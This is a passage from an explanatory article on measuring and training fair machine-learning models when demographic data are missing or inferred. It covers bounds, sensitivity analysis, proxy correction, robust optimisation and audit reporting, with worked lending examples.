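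One solution is to assume that there is none, which gives a single estimate. That estimate was almost exactly right for the Florida reoffending data. For the Adult income data, the estimated ratio of the two sexes' favourable-decision rates was off by 0.047, and it was off by 0.162 under a different assumption about the structure of the data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), a companion paper with the same main title, uses assumptions of this kind to build a complete artificial dataset for testing a model, and names bounds as a next step.

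To bound the disparity, Ramineni and colleagues reduce the problem to three yes-or-no variables. These have eight possible combinations, each with an unknown probability, and the available tables supply six independent equations, which leaves two quantities free. They try 100 values of each and calculate the disparity for every pair that the tables allow. The number of unknowns doubles with each added variable, so this brute-force search would soon become impractical for a real lending model.

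They tested it on 25,000 simulated cases, including many where the two datasets disagreed about the variable they shared. The range always contained the true value, but the average range for demographic parity was 57 points wide. An analyst who needs a single estimate could take the midpoint of the range or the average over all the allowed populations. That average was off by only 0.2 points across all the cases, but its errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so it could be badly wrong for any one model. The simulated populations were also random, which makes errors in opposite directions likely to cancel. The errors may not cancel in real populations, where discrimination can run mostly in one direction.

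A range can settle a practical question if it falls entirely on one side of a threshold. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a possible sign of discrimination. In the test on the Adult data, every possible value of the ratio was below 0.8, so the auditor could flag possible discrimination without knowing the exact ratio.

### How far from MAR before the conclusion changes?

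The ends of an assumption-free range are usually reached only in strange populations. For the gap in case (ii) to be 36 points, every refused member of a and every approved member of b must have answered the question. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases between such extremes and the assumption that data are missing at random (MAR). The analyst chooses one kind of departure from MAR, represents its size with a number, and varies that number until the conclusion changes.

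In case (ii), MAR requires members of a and b who received the same decision to be equally likely to answer. Keep this for approved applicants, so that 120 of their 200 blanks come from a. For refused applicants, let k be the odds that a member of a answers divided by the odds that a member of b answers. MAR means k = 1. The records have 320 refused members of a and 240 of b, so the number of refused blanks from a is

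440 × (320/240) / (320/240 + k)

and the results are:

| k | Refused blanks from a | Approval rate, a | Approval rate, b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 320 | 48.4% | 52.6% | −4.2 points |
| 0.76 | 280 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 (MAR) | 251 | 51.2% | 48.3% | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 176 | 54.7% | 44.2% | 10.5 points |
| 6 (the truth) | 80 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |

The gap disappears at k = 0.76, where 53% of a's refused applicants and 60% of b's answered. A difference that small is easy to believe, so the lender shouldn't claim on this evidence that it favours a. It also shouldn't claim that the gap is small, since k = 2 gives a gap of 10.5 points. The lender has to argue for a plausible range of k from what it knows about its applicants.

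If the lender knows the group sizes, it can reject MAR, which implies that a has 1,171 members rather than 1,000. It also no longer needs an assumption about refused applicants, because the gap now depends only on x, the number of approved applicants from a who did not answer. The gap is zero at x = 20, which would require 96% of a's approved applicants to have answered but only 64% of b's. A lender that finds this far-fetched can conclude that it approves a at a higher rate. If it assumes MAR for approved applicants alone, x is 120 and the gap is exactly 20 points.

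*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a general tool for this kind of analysis. The user draws a causal graph of the suspected bias, picks a parameter for its strength, and adds any other assumptions. A program then finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure. The tool can account for mismeasured outcomes and for people missing from the data because of earlier decisions, but it assumes that group membership is known. Across 14 common fairness datasets, small biases often made the range too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to these biases and predictive parity the most. An audit that reports only a predictive-parity gap, with no sensitivity analysis, therefore deserves particular suspicion.

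An analysis can also start from an assumption other than MAR. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) begins by assuming that a summary measure has no effect on whether people respond, given the true value and the other features. It then allows an effect up to a stated limit. Each higher limit gives a range that contains the previous one, so readers can choose the limit they find believable.

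### Ranges too wide to act on

Partial identification has drawn objections for as long as economists have used it. Manski reports that most of the objections are to the bounds themselves, since many researchers prefer to give one number even when it is poorly supported. He attributes this preference to incentives, because both scientists and the public reward definite answers.

A regulator deciding whether to investigate a mortgage lender learns almost nothing from a range of possible disparities that includes large ones in both directions. Worse, a lender could benefit from keeping bad records. If regulators act only when the whole range is above zero, missing race data makes action less likely because it widens the range. Regulators could instead require a lender to show that the whole range is below some limit, and then missing data would count against the lender. But that could punish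 a fair lender whose applicants don't want to state their race.

A single estimate hides this uncertainty from the reader without reducing it. Kallus and colleagues argue that a wide range is a useful warning against drawing conclusions from poor data, and that auditors can use its width to decide which extra data to acquire. In their examples, income was hardly worth adding to county in the mortgage data, but medications were well worth adding to genetic markers in the warfarin data.

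For the lender in case (ii), the survey of group sizes cuts the range from 66 points to 40. After that, only the 200 approved applicants whose group is missing matter, and each one who states their group narrows the range by 0.2 points. The lender doesn't need to contact the 440 refused applicants, who are probably harder to reach. A random sample of 50 of the 200 would be enough for an estimate, if they all replied. If 30 of them belonged to group a, the lender could estimate the gap at 20 points, with a margin of error of about 5.

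## Training fairer models with missing or inferred attributes

A lender that finds a disparity will usually want a model that reduces it. Most training methods for this adjust the model until the difference between groups is small, so they require data on each applicant's group. If race is missing for many applicants, the usual solution is to guess it and train on the guesses.

### The basic pipeline

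Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, consider a developer with two datasets that share the same features. One records outcomes but not groups, and the other records groups. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Train an attribute classifier on the rows with group records, so that it predicts A from the features.
2. Use it to give everyone else a predicted group, Â.
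3. Train the main model under a fairness constraint, with Â in place of A.

For demographic parity, a common form of the third step is to find the model that minimises

prediction error + λ × |P(Ŷ = 1 | Â = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Â = b)|

A larger λ gives more weight to closing the gap, usually at some cost in accuracy.

This procedure can work well. Kenfack and colleagues tried it on the Adult income data, using recorded group membership for 20% of people. It cut the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions from 17.1 percentage points to 0.9, although the attribute classifier misclassified 15% of people. Training with a fairness constraint on the true groups cut the gap to 0.5 points.

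### How wrong labels affect the constraint

As with true-positive rates, label errors that are unrelated to the lender's decisions shrink the measured gap in approval rates. If the first lender's attribute classifier mislabels 20% of each group in this way, the approval rates for the two labels are 57% and 48%, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. With two groups, the general rule is

measured gap = true gap × (1 − P(A = b | Â = a) − P(A = a | Â = b))

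Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, derive the matching bound on the error. Under this rule, a measured gap of zero means a true gap of zero, unless the labels are no better than chance. But if a constraint allows a small measured gap, the true gap can be larger. For example, if the lender limits the measured gap to 3 points, the true gap can be 5.

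The rule fails when the classifier's errors are related to the decisions. Suppose a new model approves 500 of the 1,000 white applicants and 400 of the 1,000 Black applicants. The classifier mislabels 200 white applicants as Black and 200 Black applicants as white. If the model approves 125 of the mislabeled white applicants and 75 of the mislabeled Black applicants, it approves 450 of the 1,000 people with each label, so the measured gap is zero even though the true gap is 10 points.

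Training can push a model to approve more of the white applicants mislabelled as Black. This reduces the measured gap, and it may reduce accuracy less than approving more Black applicants would.

### Correcting for the proxies' errors

Zhu and colleagues try to estimate how often the labels are wrong and correct the measured gap accordingly. Their method needs three proxies but nobody's true group:

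1. Give each person a label from each proxy.
2. Count how often each combination of labels occurs, and find the error rates that would produce those counts.
3. Calculate the approval rates by label, and use the error rates to work out the true ones.

The second step assumes that the proxies make their errors independently. Among people with the same decision k, this means that

P(Â₁, Â₂, Â₃ | Ŷ = k) = Σ P(A = a | Ŷ = k) × P(Â₁ | A = a, Ŷ = k) × P(Â₂ | A = a, Ŷ = k) × P(Â₃ | A = a, Ŷ = k)

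where the sum runs over the groups. For example, suppose there are two equally common groups and three proxies with the same error rate. If each proxy is wrong about 20% of people, all three agree 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the time. If each is wrong about 30%, they agree 37% of the time. The developer can therefore read the error rate from the agreement rate. Agreement of 52% would also fit proxies that are wrong 80% of the time, so the method has to assume that they do better than chance.

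For the lender whose classifier mislabels 20% of each group, the third step is a pair of equations. It approved 570 people labelled white and 480 labelled Black. If w and b are the numbers of white and Black applicants it approved, then

0.8w + 0.2b = 570

0.2w + 0.8b = 480

The solution is w = 600 and b = 450, which gives the true gap of 15 points.

The correction fails if the proxies share their errors. Three copies of the same proxy always agree, so the method would estimate their error rate as zero. This is a concern for race, since many proxies rely on the same names and census tables.

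Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the Florida reoffending data, using three proxies that predict race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. The true gap was about 20 points. Using the proxies' labels directly misstated it by 41% to 51% of its size, depending on the model under test, and weighting people by their predicted probabilities misstated it by 58% to 67%. The correction reduced the error to 11% to 31% when it used the same error rates for everyone. Estimating separate error rates for each decision is recommended in theory, but it gave larger errors of 15% to 45%, probably because the proxies did not meet the method's requirements within the smaller sets of people.

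Zhu and colleagues tested training on only one dataset, CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a model that predicts whether someone is smiling. When training constrained the uncorrected gap between men and women, the true gap was 5.8 points and accuracy was 84.2%. Six versions of the correction left gaps of 1.5 to 4.5 points, with accuracies of 84.7% to 86.0%. Training on people's true sex left a gap of 2.1 points, with an accuracy of 86.5%. But only one of the three proxies was real. They added random errors to its labels and simulated the other two from the result, which made independence much easier to achieve than it would be with names.

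They prefer weak proxies partly for privacy. Seeing a proxy label that is wrong at random 40% of the time changes the odds that someone belongs to a group by a factor of at most 1.5. But the method needs three proxies, and three independent labels that agree change the odds by a factor of about 3.4, so the protection is weaker than it is with a single proxy.

### Enforcing fairness only where the label is reliable

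Kenfack and colleagues leave people out of the training data if their predicted group is too uncertain. Their method, FairDSR, works as follows:

1. Train the attribute classifier and keep a running average of its weights, which gives steadier predictions than the latest version alone.
2. Run the averaged classifier several times on each person, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and average the resulting probabilities.
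3. Calculate each person's uncertainty, u = −Σ pₐ × log pₐ, where pₐ is the average probability of belonging to group a.
4. Train the main model under a fairness constraint, using only people whose u is below a cutoff.

With two groups, u ranges from 0 when the prediction is certain to 0.69 when both groups are equally likely. The best cutoff for the Adult data was 0.30, which keeps people whose more likely group has a probability of at least 91%. For the Florida data it was 0.60, which lowers that minimum to about 71%.

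The developers also tried keeping everyone but giving less weight to people with uncertain labels. These are the results for logistic regression, with gaps in favourable predictions in percentage points:

| Training method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | Florida, accuracy | Florida, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 85.1% | 17.1 | 68.1% | 28.5 |
| True groups | 82.9% | 0.5 | 63.4% | 3.2 |
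| Predicted groups, everyone | 82.9% | 0.9 | 63.4% | 4.9 |
| Predicted groups, reliable labels only | 83.0% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 8.5 |
| Predicted groups, weighted by reliability | 84.6% | 3.2 | 67.2% | 2.7 |

On the Adult data, restricting training to reliable labels made almost no difference compared with the basic pipeline. On the Florida data, it raised accuracy by 4.2 points but widened the gap. Weighting did better there, raising accuracy and narrowing the gap. Tests with random forests give stronger evidence for FairDSR. Kenfack and colleagues varied λ and compared accuracy at similar levels of fairness, and FairDSR usually beat the basic pipeline and sometimes beat training on the true groups.

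Kenfack and colleagues' explanation is that a model can hardly discriminate against people if their features do not reveal their group, so constraining its decisions about them reduces accuracy with little benefit. Their comparison of datasets partly supports this. In law school data where the classifier could barely predict the group, an unconstrained model had a gap of 1.4 points. But the Florida data and a newer version of the Adult data had similar average uncertainty (0.39 and 0.42) but very different gaps (28 and 6 points).

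They also trained unconstrained models on only the people whose group was hard to predict. In one test on the Adult data, the gap was 0.9 points, compared with 12.3 for a model trained on people whose group was easy to predict. But accuracy fell from 84% to 77%, and predicting that nobody earns over $50,000 is right about three quarters of the time. The small gap may therefore only reflect how little the model had learned.

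If people are left out, the constraint may also not cover Black applicants who live outside Black neighbourhoods, as can happen with a high cutoff in an audit. Kenfack and colleagues found that minority groups remained in the training data at strict cutoffs, but they acknowledge that unequal effects are possible.

### Learning who withholds their group

The basic pipeline treats a blank as if it said nothing about the person's group. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, use the blank as evidence. Their model learns how often each group withholds its membership and combines this with the prediction from the features:

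P(A = a | X, blank) ∝ P(A = a | X) × P(blank | A = a)

The symbol ∝ means the results for all groups are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose an applicant's features make her equally likely to be Black or white, and 80% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants leave the race box blank. If she leaves it blank, the probability that she is Black rises from 50% to 67%.

Jiang and colleagues then use these probabilities to train the main model, without rounding them to a single label. They draw a group for each person at random according to the probabilities, calculate the fairness gap, repeat this 100 times, and use the average gap as the training penalty. They prove that, for a penalty between 0 and 1, the chance of the average from N draws being off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). With 100 draws, this bound still allows up to a 27% chance of an error above 0.1, but they found 100 draws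 enough in practice.

If the same network predicts groups and outcomes, training could reduce the fairness penalty by changing the group predictions, for instance by relabelling refused Black applicants as white. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by letting the penalty change the decisions but not the group predictions. The method usually did worse without this safeguard.

Averaging over random draws is similar to weighting people by their probabilities, which can misstate a disparity when people with the same name and address get different decisions depending on their race. Here the main model and the attribute classifier use the same features, so people with the same features get the same decision. The estimated gap in approval rates is therefore right if the probabilities are right. The estimated gap in true-positive rates can still be wrong, because the model assumes that members of the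 two groups with the same features repay equally often, and they may not.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data and CelebA. They hid group membership for 40% of people in one group and 80% in the other, and hid a quarter of all outcomes. For sex in the Adult data, the model estimated the shares with missing group membership at 43% and 86%, with standard deviations of about 16 points. For CelebA, it estimated 34% and 67%. In their plots, the method generally had smaller gaps in equalized odds and equal opportunity than three alternatives at similar accuracy, unless an alternative had access to the true groups and outcomes.

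These tests matched the method's main assumption that disclosure depends only on group membership. The second lender's case (i) has this pattern, and deletion already gives the right approval rates there. In case (ii), where refused members of group b are especially likely to leave the question blank, a single disclosure rate for each group would be wrong. The method has not yet been shown to work in such cases.

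### Preparing for the worst imputation

Someone might also hide group records deliberately to make a system look fair. Lina and Silva study this in *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (2023), for networks of people where a model predicts something about each person from their own features and those of the people they are linked to. They argue that withholding records is a realistic form of manipulation because it looks like an ordinary data failure, whereas altering records can leave inconsistencies.

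In their small example of credit decisions, the gap between men and women is 25 points among people whose gender is recorded. Filling in each missing gender with the most common one among the person's contacts reduces the measured gap to 9 points. The least favourable way of filling in the missing values would raise it to 47 points.

Finding the most misleading set of records to hide is computationally hard in general, but Lina and Silva found a simple method that works well. It hides the groups of people with few links, for whom network models tend to make poor predictions. When fewer than half of the records remained, standard imputation made the data look fairer than they were.

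Their defence, Better Fair than Sorry, trains three networks together:

- **The classifier** predicts outcomes, and tries to keep information about people's groups out of its internal calculations.
- **The group predictor** tries to work out people's groups from those internal calculations. The better it does, the more biased the classifier counts as being.
- **The imputer** fills in the missing groups. It has to match the known groups, but it also chooses values that make the classifier look as biased as possible.

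Lina and Silva prove that, if training succeeds, the classifier minimises the largest demographic parity gap that the imputer can produce:

min over classifiers of max over imputations of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Â = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Â = 0)|

This guarantee depends on which imputations are possible. If the imputer could assign groups freely, any model that approved some people whose group is missing and refused others would have a fairness gap under some assignment. In practice, the imputer must also predict the known groups well, which limits the worst-case gap, but the proof omits this requirement.

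The experiments used six datasets, with 30% of group records kept. The method had the smallest demographic parity gap on five of them, beating the next-best method by 0.1 to 1.3 points. On bail data, its gap was 6.7 points, compared with 7.9 for the best alternative and 19.1 for a model with no fairness training. On the sixth dataset, which covers credit cards, two other methods had slightly smaller gaps. Accuracy was similar to that of the other fairness methods, so preparing for the worst case reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, in these experiments. The gains are modest, though, and the 0.1-point lead comes from a dataset of only 403 basketball players.

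### How accurate do the inferred groups need to be?

In *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, Wang and Singh (2025) tested how six fairness methods respond as group labels become less accurate. They used the Florida data and records of 30,000 credit card customers, and reversed people's group labels to set the labels' accuracy at chosen levels between 0% and 100%. They then calculated the rate of favourable predictions for each true group and measured fairness as the lower rate divided by the higher rate.

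Fairness generally improved as the labels became more accurate, while the accuracy of the main model barely changed. The two methods most sensitive to wrong labels were the threshold optimizer, which sets a different cutoff for each group after training, and resampling, which changes how often each group appears in the training data. The least sensitive was the disparate impact remover, which adjusts the features so that their distributions look similar in both groups. With labels more than 90% accurate, the threshold optimizer gave the fairest results, but at 70% to 80% all six methods did about equally well.

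The threshold optimizer and the disparate impact remover also did well when every group label was wrong. These methods use the labels both in training and when making decisions, so swapping the names of the two groups throughout still leaves the same people grouped together. Labels that are right half the time are the worst case because they carry no information about who belongs to which group.

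Wang and Singh also used data on 736 politicians on Twitter, whose gender they inferred with three existing models. The main model predicted each politician's party. Without any fairness method, the ratio between the groups' rates was 0.52. The best result with inferred gender was 0.73, a large improvement but still below the employment regulators' threshold of 0.8. With true gender, the ratio was 0.94.

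With labels that were about 75% accurate, all six methods gave fairer results than using no fairness method on all three datasets. Wang and Singh recommend using inferred groups only if they are at least that accurate. But this threshold is a poor general rule because the simulated errors, though sometimes more common in one group, were random within each group, unlike errors from inferring groups from names and addresses. The Twitter test had realistic errors, but its test set contained only about 150 people.

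### Does missing data change the recommended method?

Tomar examined whether missing group labels change which fairness method a developer chooses after trying several. The study used US census survey data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment, and compared five options: ordinary training, two ways of mixing training examples, reweighting, and group-specific thresholds that aim for equalized odds. Tomar used an automatic rule to recommend one of the five.

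Tomar hid race and sex labels in ten ways. In seven, labels were missing completely at random (MCAR), with 0% to 80% of them left. In the other three, labels were missing not at random (MNAR), and people outside the largest combination of race and sex kept theirs at a quarter of the rate of those in it. In all ten, everyone's race and sex were still available to the audit for measuring the results and choosing a method.

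Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But when Tomar reran audits with complete labels and a different random seed, it changed in 53.8%. These results don't establish that missing labels hardly matter.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. The rerun changed both the random steps and the sample of people, and Tomar acknowledges that a rerun on the same people would probably have changed fewer recommendations. Hiding labels left the sample the same, so it can account for the 37.3% by itself. Hiding more labels also increased the effect, from 20.1% of comparisons with 80% of labels left to 43.4% with 10% left. The high rate for reruns mostly shows that the audit's recommendations were already unstable.

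Real audits also lack the labels that Tomar kept for evaluation. A lender whose records hide most of a disparity, as in case (ii), might not look for a fairness method. Even when a recommendation stays the same, the recommended model can become less fair.

With no labels left, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but this figure is too high. Two of the five methods need labels, and without them they produce the same model as ordinary training. The rule broke these ties alphabetically and counted a different method name as a changed recommendation. Counting identical models as one reduces the figure to 43.7%.

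### Levelling down

Tomar also checked whether methods that reduced a gap by race or by sex harmed smaller groups defined by both, such as Black women. With the equalized-odds thresholds, 94.2% of these reductions came with a larger gap between the smaller groups or lower accuracy for the worst-off one. Between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed and sample, the figure was 55.0%.

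Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off group, so the harm was not limited to a few small groups. Part of that fall arose because the thresholds were chosen for high balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among people with positive outcomes and the accuracy among people with negative outcomes. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-off group. The method narrowed the gaps by making predictions worse for nearly everyone, which critics of fairness methods call levelling down.

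Equalized odds makes this likely when a model predicts more accurately for one group than another. Suppose that, at a false-positive rate of 10%, a model can reach a true-positive rate of 80% in one group but only 60% in the other. Both groups must have the same pair of rates, so the first group's rates have to worsen to a pair that the model can also reach in the second.

An auditor who set a sensible limit on accuracy loss would have rejected nearly all of these models. When the thresholds reduced a gap, accuracy was within one point of ordinary training in only 1.7% of cases. Of those cases, 61.7% harmed the smaller groups, a rate Tomar could not distinguish from the 55.0% baseline.

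### What an audit should report

Tomar proposes that every audit report state nine things:

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | The methods it considered; the rule for choosing between them, including accuracy limits and tie-breaks; and which methods gave identical predictions |
| How meaningful is a difference? | How often the result changes in reruns with complete labels; how many labels were available; and how the others came to be missing |
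| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combinations of groups, such as race and sex; accuracy for the worst-off group beside overall accuracy; and which group is worst off, and how often that changes |

New York City already requires published audits of automated hiring tools to give results for combinations of sex and race, and to state how many people's groups are unknown. Its rules also let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, so a report needs to state whether any were left out.

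Tomar says the list takes little effort to follow because it needs no group records that an institution doesn't already hold. That is true of describing the methods, but an auditor with incomplete records cannot rerun the audit with complete labels. Deletion and proxies also cause errors in the gaps and accuracy figures. A report on the second lender in case (ii) could include all nine items and still give the gap as 2.9 points, because the list doesn't include the range of gaps that the missing records allow.

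## Choosing a fairness principle when group membership is unknown

A lender that reports its approval gap, and the range of gaps possible given its missing records, still has to decide whether approval rates are the right thing to compare. The first imaginary lender fails demographic parity by 15 points but satisfies predictive parity exactly, so whether it has a problem depends on which principle it chooses.

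### The right principle and the checkable principle

Which fairness principle suits a decision is a moral question, and often a legal one, but the lender may be tempted to adopt whichever principle it can check with its records. Whether it can check a principle is a statistical question that depends on why group membership is missing.

Choosing a fairness criterion because the available data can measure it can go badly wrong. If disclosure of group membership depends only on the lender's decisions, the complete rows give the right precision for each group but the wrong approval and error rates. A lender that adopts whatever those rows can measure will adopt predictive parity, the only one of the four criteria that it passes. Predictive parity means that approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups, which does not help the 140 creditworthy Black applicants the lender refused. Choosing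 a criterion this way could also let a lender get an easier standard by keeping poor records.

However, a principle that nobody can check gives refused applicants nothing to enforce. Suppose a regulator demands equal opportunity from lenders that know only whether the people they approved repaid. Every group's measured true-positive rate is then 100%, so every lender passes. Comparing approval rates is a cruder test, but some lenders would fail it. Collecting better data also costs money and reduces privacy, and a regulator has to weigh both when deciding what to demand.

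This second argument is about enforcement. It supports using approval rates as a warning sign where nobody can measure equal opportunity, but it doesn't show that fairness means equal approval rates. A lender should therefore choose a principle based on what is at stake in the decision, then work out what data it would need to check whether its decisions meet that principle. If the lender has to measure something else in the meantime, it should call that measure a substitute.

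### What each principle needs to know

The main candidates differ greatly in how much they require anyone to know about groups:

| Principle | Group data needed to apply it | Group data needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the sensitive attribute | None | None |
| Parity between groups | Usually, during training | Yes, or an estimate or range |
| Similar treatment of similar people | None, but it needs a measure of similarity | None, but it needs the same measure |
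| Protecting the worst-off group | None, for some methods | Yes, if the groups are defined by race or sex |

The principle of ignoring the attribute only requires that the system not use it as an input. In the invented town, the lender that looks only at income satisfies this principle while approving 70% of group a and 30% of group b. Some people will find that acceptable because income is relevant to repayment. That defence is weaker if the lender instead uses addresses, which can reveal a lot about race and may have little to do with repayment. Wang and colleagues consider the principle generally insufficient for this reason.

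Similar treatment of similar people, or individual fairness, compares pairs of people instead of groups:

difference between two people's decisions ≤ L × difference between the two people

For example, suppose a lender measures the difference between applicants by income in thousands of dollars and sets L to 0.02. Two applicants whose incomes differ by $2,000 may then differ by at most 4 percentage points in their chance of approval. A hard income cutoff breaks this rule because an applicant just above the cutoff is certain of a loan and one just below it has no chance.

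A lender can treat similar applicants similarly without group records, but it has to decide which differences matter. If it counts credit history, people whom earlier lenders unfairly refused will look different from people who got loans, and the rule will allow the lender to treat them differently. Wang and colleagues add that enforcing the rule uniformly can restrict decisions about some groups more than others, and so widen disparities between them.

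Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals. A decision about a person satisfies it if the decision would have been the same had their race been different. Checking this requires a causal model of how race affects everything else in the person's file, so it usually takes more information than checking parity.

The principle of protecting the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. In machine learning, this means choosing the model that gives the worst-served group the best result. Wang and colleagues instead express the principle as minimising the variance between groups' average benefits, which is a different goal. Minimising variance would mean choosing an average benefit of 60 for both groups over 90 for one and 70 for the other. Under Rawls's principle, the unequal result is better because the worse-off group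 gets 70 instead of 60. The principle therefore gives no reason to lower one group's benefit just to make the groups equal.

### Protecting the worst-off without knowing who they are

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model is about a person. A small group contributes little to the average, so the model can serve it badly. Its members may then stop using the service, which leaves even less data about them for the next model.

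Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, try to prevent this with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). DRO minimises the highest average loss that anyone could produce by reweighting the population, up to a limit. If α is the share of the population in the smallest group the developer wants to protect, the limit is

r = (1/α − 1)²

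where r is measured by chi-square divergence, which increases as the weights become more uneven. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this worst case is at least as high as the average loss in any group of that size or larger. Pushing it down therefore puts a ceiling on every such group's loss, whoever belongs to it.

In practice, the developer picks a cutoff η and minimises the average of

max(0, loss − η)²

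With η = 1, losses of 0.5, 2 and 3 contribute 0, 1 and 4. People for whom the model works well contribute nothing, and those with the highest losses contribute the most.

Hashimoto and colleagues first simulated two equally large groups that the model initially served equally well. Users left at a rate equal to the model's error rate for their group. With ordinary training, small random differences grew until one group had almost disappeared after 500 rounds. With distributionally robust optimization (DRO), accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80%.

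They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked online workers to retype tweets using the systems and collected 1,000 people's ratings. In dynamics simulated from these ratings, DRO raised median satisfaction with the system for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The share willing to keep using it rose from 70% to 85%, while the figures for Standard American English fell slightly. But the workers typed assigned tweets, so their ratings may differ from those of people who write that way themselves.

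Hashimoto and colleagues call DRO unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the group it protects may not have suffered discrimination.

For the first lender, DRO would target a worst-case error rate, not the 15-point gap in approvals. The lender was wrong about 240 white applicants and 230 Black applicants, or 23.5% of everyone. Each group is half of the applicants, so α = 0.5 and r = 1. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and each right decision as 0, reweighting the applicants within that limit could raise the error rate to 66%, although the true rates are 24% for white applicants and 23% for Black applicants. DRO is designed to reduce that 66% by giving more weight to the 470 mistakes, which are split almost evenly by race.

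Which group is worst off also depends on what counts as a loss. By overall error rate, white applicants are slightly worse off. If only refusing a creditworthy person counts, Black applicants are worse off, since the lender refuses 28% of creditworthy Black applicants and 20% of creditworthy white applicants. A developer using a method called "fairness without demographics" therefore still chooses whose losses matter.

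Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, wanted to avoid chasing scattered mistakes. Their method, ARL, trains two models against each other. The main model predicts outcomes, and an adversary looks at people's features and true outcomes to find where the main model does badly. Together they solve

min over main models of max over adversaries of Σ λᵢ × lossᵢ

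where λᵢ is the weight the adversary gives person i. If fᵢ is the adversary's output for that person, between 0 and 1, and n is the number of people, then

λᵢ = 1 + n × fᵢ / Σ fⱼ

Suppose the adversary returns 0.9 for a tenth of the people and 0.1 for the rest. The average output is 0.18, so each person in the first set gets a weight of 6 and everyone else gets about 1.6. A simple adversary can raise the weights only of people who share some pattern, such as young applicants with low incomes who repaid, so it can't pick out isolated mistakes.

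Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from three datasets before training, then used them to score the results. For each group, they calculated how often the model ranked a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. These are the percentages for the worst-served group, averaged over ten runs:

| | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income data | 86.7% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
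| Law school data | 79.0% | 68.3% | 79.8% |
| Florida reoffending data | 67.4% | 61.6% | 65.8% |

The DRO figures are for the version tuned for overall performance, which did better than the original version on all three datasets. ARL improved results for the worst-served group on two datasets and slightly worsened them on the third. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that unreliable outcomes in the Florida data hurt the results, since neither method can distinguish a model's mistake from a wrong record. In a separate test, they deliberately corrupted outcomes in the Adult data. The two methods did about equally well until more than 20% of outcomes were wrong, when DRO's performance dropped sharply.

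ARL also needs the features and outcomes to reveal something about people's groups. A simple model could predict race with 90% accuracy in the Adult data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in the Florida data. These accuracies fit the pattern of results, but the first two datasets are mostly white, so a model that labelled everyone white would also score well on them. Lahoti and colleagues say they can make no guarantees for a group that can't be inferred at all from the data.

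A method that uses group records can still do worse for the worst-served group if it pursues a different goal. Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with training that reduces gaps in error rates between known groups. On the Adult data, the gap-reducing method scored 83.5% for the worst-served group, below both ARL and ordinary training. On the law school data, it scored 80.5%, slightly above ARL.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues' survey cites some in which helping the worst-served group did not necessarily improve parity, and others in which it also improved measures such as equalized odds. The survey also describes work by Chakrabarti, who argues that ARL can lose track of some groups because the pattern of errors changes during training. Chakrabarti's alternative gives people more weight only where the error rate is significantly high, but it cannot guarantee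 fairness for a particular race or sex either.

These methods have one advantage over parity. The developer does not have to list the groups in advance, so the methods may help people whom separate comparisons by race and by sex would both overlook. But checking whether they did requires group records, which Lahoti and colleagues had but a real lender might not.

### Asking, inferring, bounding or doing without

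That leaves the lender four options: ask people which group they belong to, infer it, calculate the range of gaps between groups that is consistent with its records, or use a method that doesn't require group membership.

Asking people which group they belong to gives the best evidence if most of them answer, but those who fear discrimination may not. Inferring their group requires no cooperation, but the lender has to make assumptions about how errors in the inferred groups relate to its decisions. Estimating a range for the disparity requires the fewest assumptions, but the range is often too wide to act on. Using a method that doesn't need groups may improve a model, but it leaves the lender unable to tell an applicant whether it treats people of different races equally.

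The lender could combine these methods by inferring race for everyone, asking a random sample to check the inferences, and reporting the range of uncertainty that remains. It can also have a third party hold the answers. Xin and colleagues point to UK government work on data intermediaries, which would let companies test their systems without seeing anyone's race. Wang and colleagues are more cautious because some people distrust third parties too, sharing data with another organisation creates another place for it to leak, and a company that cannot see the group labels cannot find mistakes in them.

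### Voluntary disclosure through secure computation

Secure multi-party computation lets two organisations calculate a result from data that neither of them can read. He and colleagues designed a system of this kind for hiring, with a company on one side and an independent third party on the other:

1. After learning the result of an application, the candidate goes to the third party's page and may give details such as ethnicity.
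2. The third party turns the answer into a number and adds a random number to it. If the answer is 2 and the random number is 57, the company receives 59 and the third party keeps −57.
3. The third party deletes the original answer and the random number. Each remaining share is meaningless alone, but together they add up to 2.
4. The two organisations run a joint calculation on their shares and the company's hiring decisions, and learn only the totals for each group.

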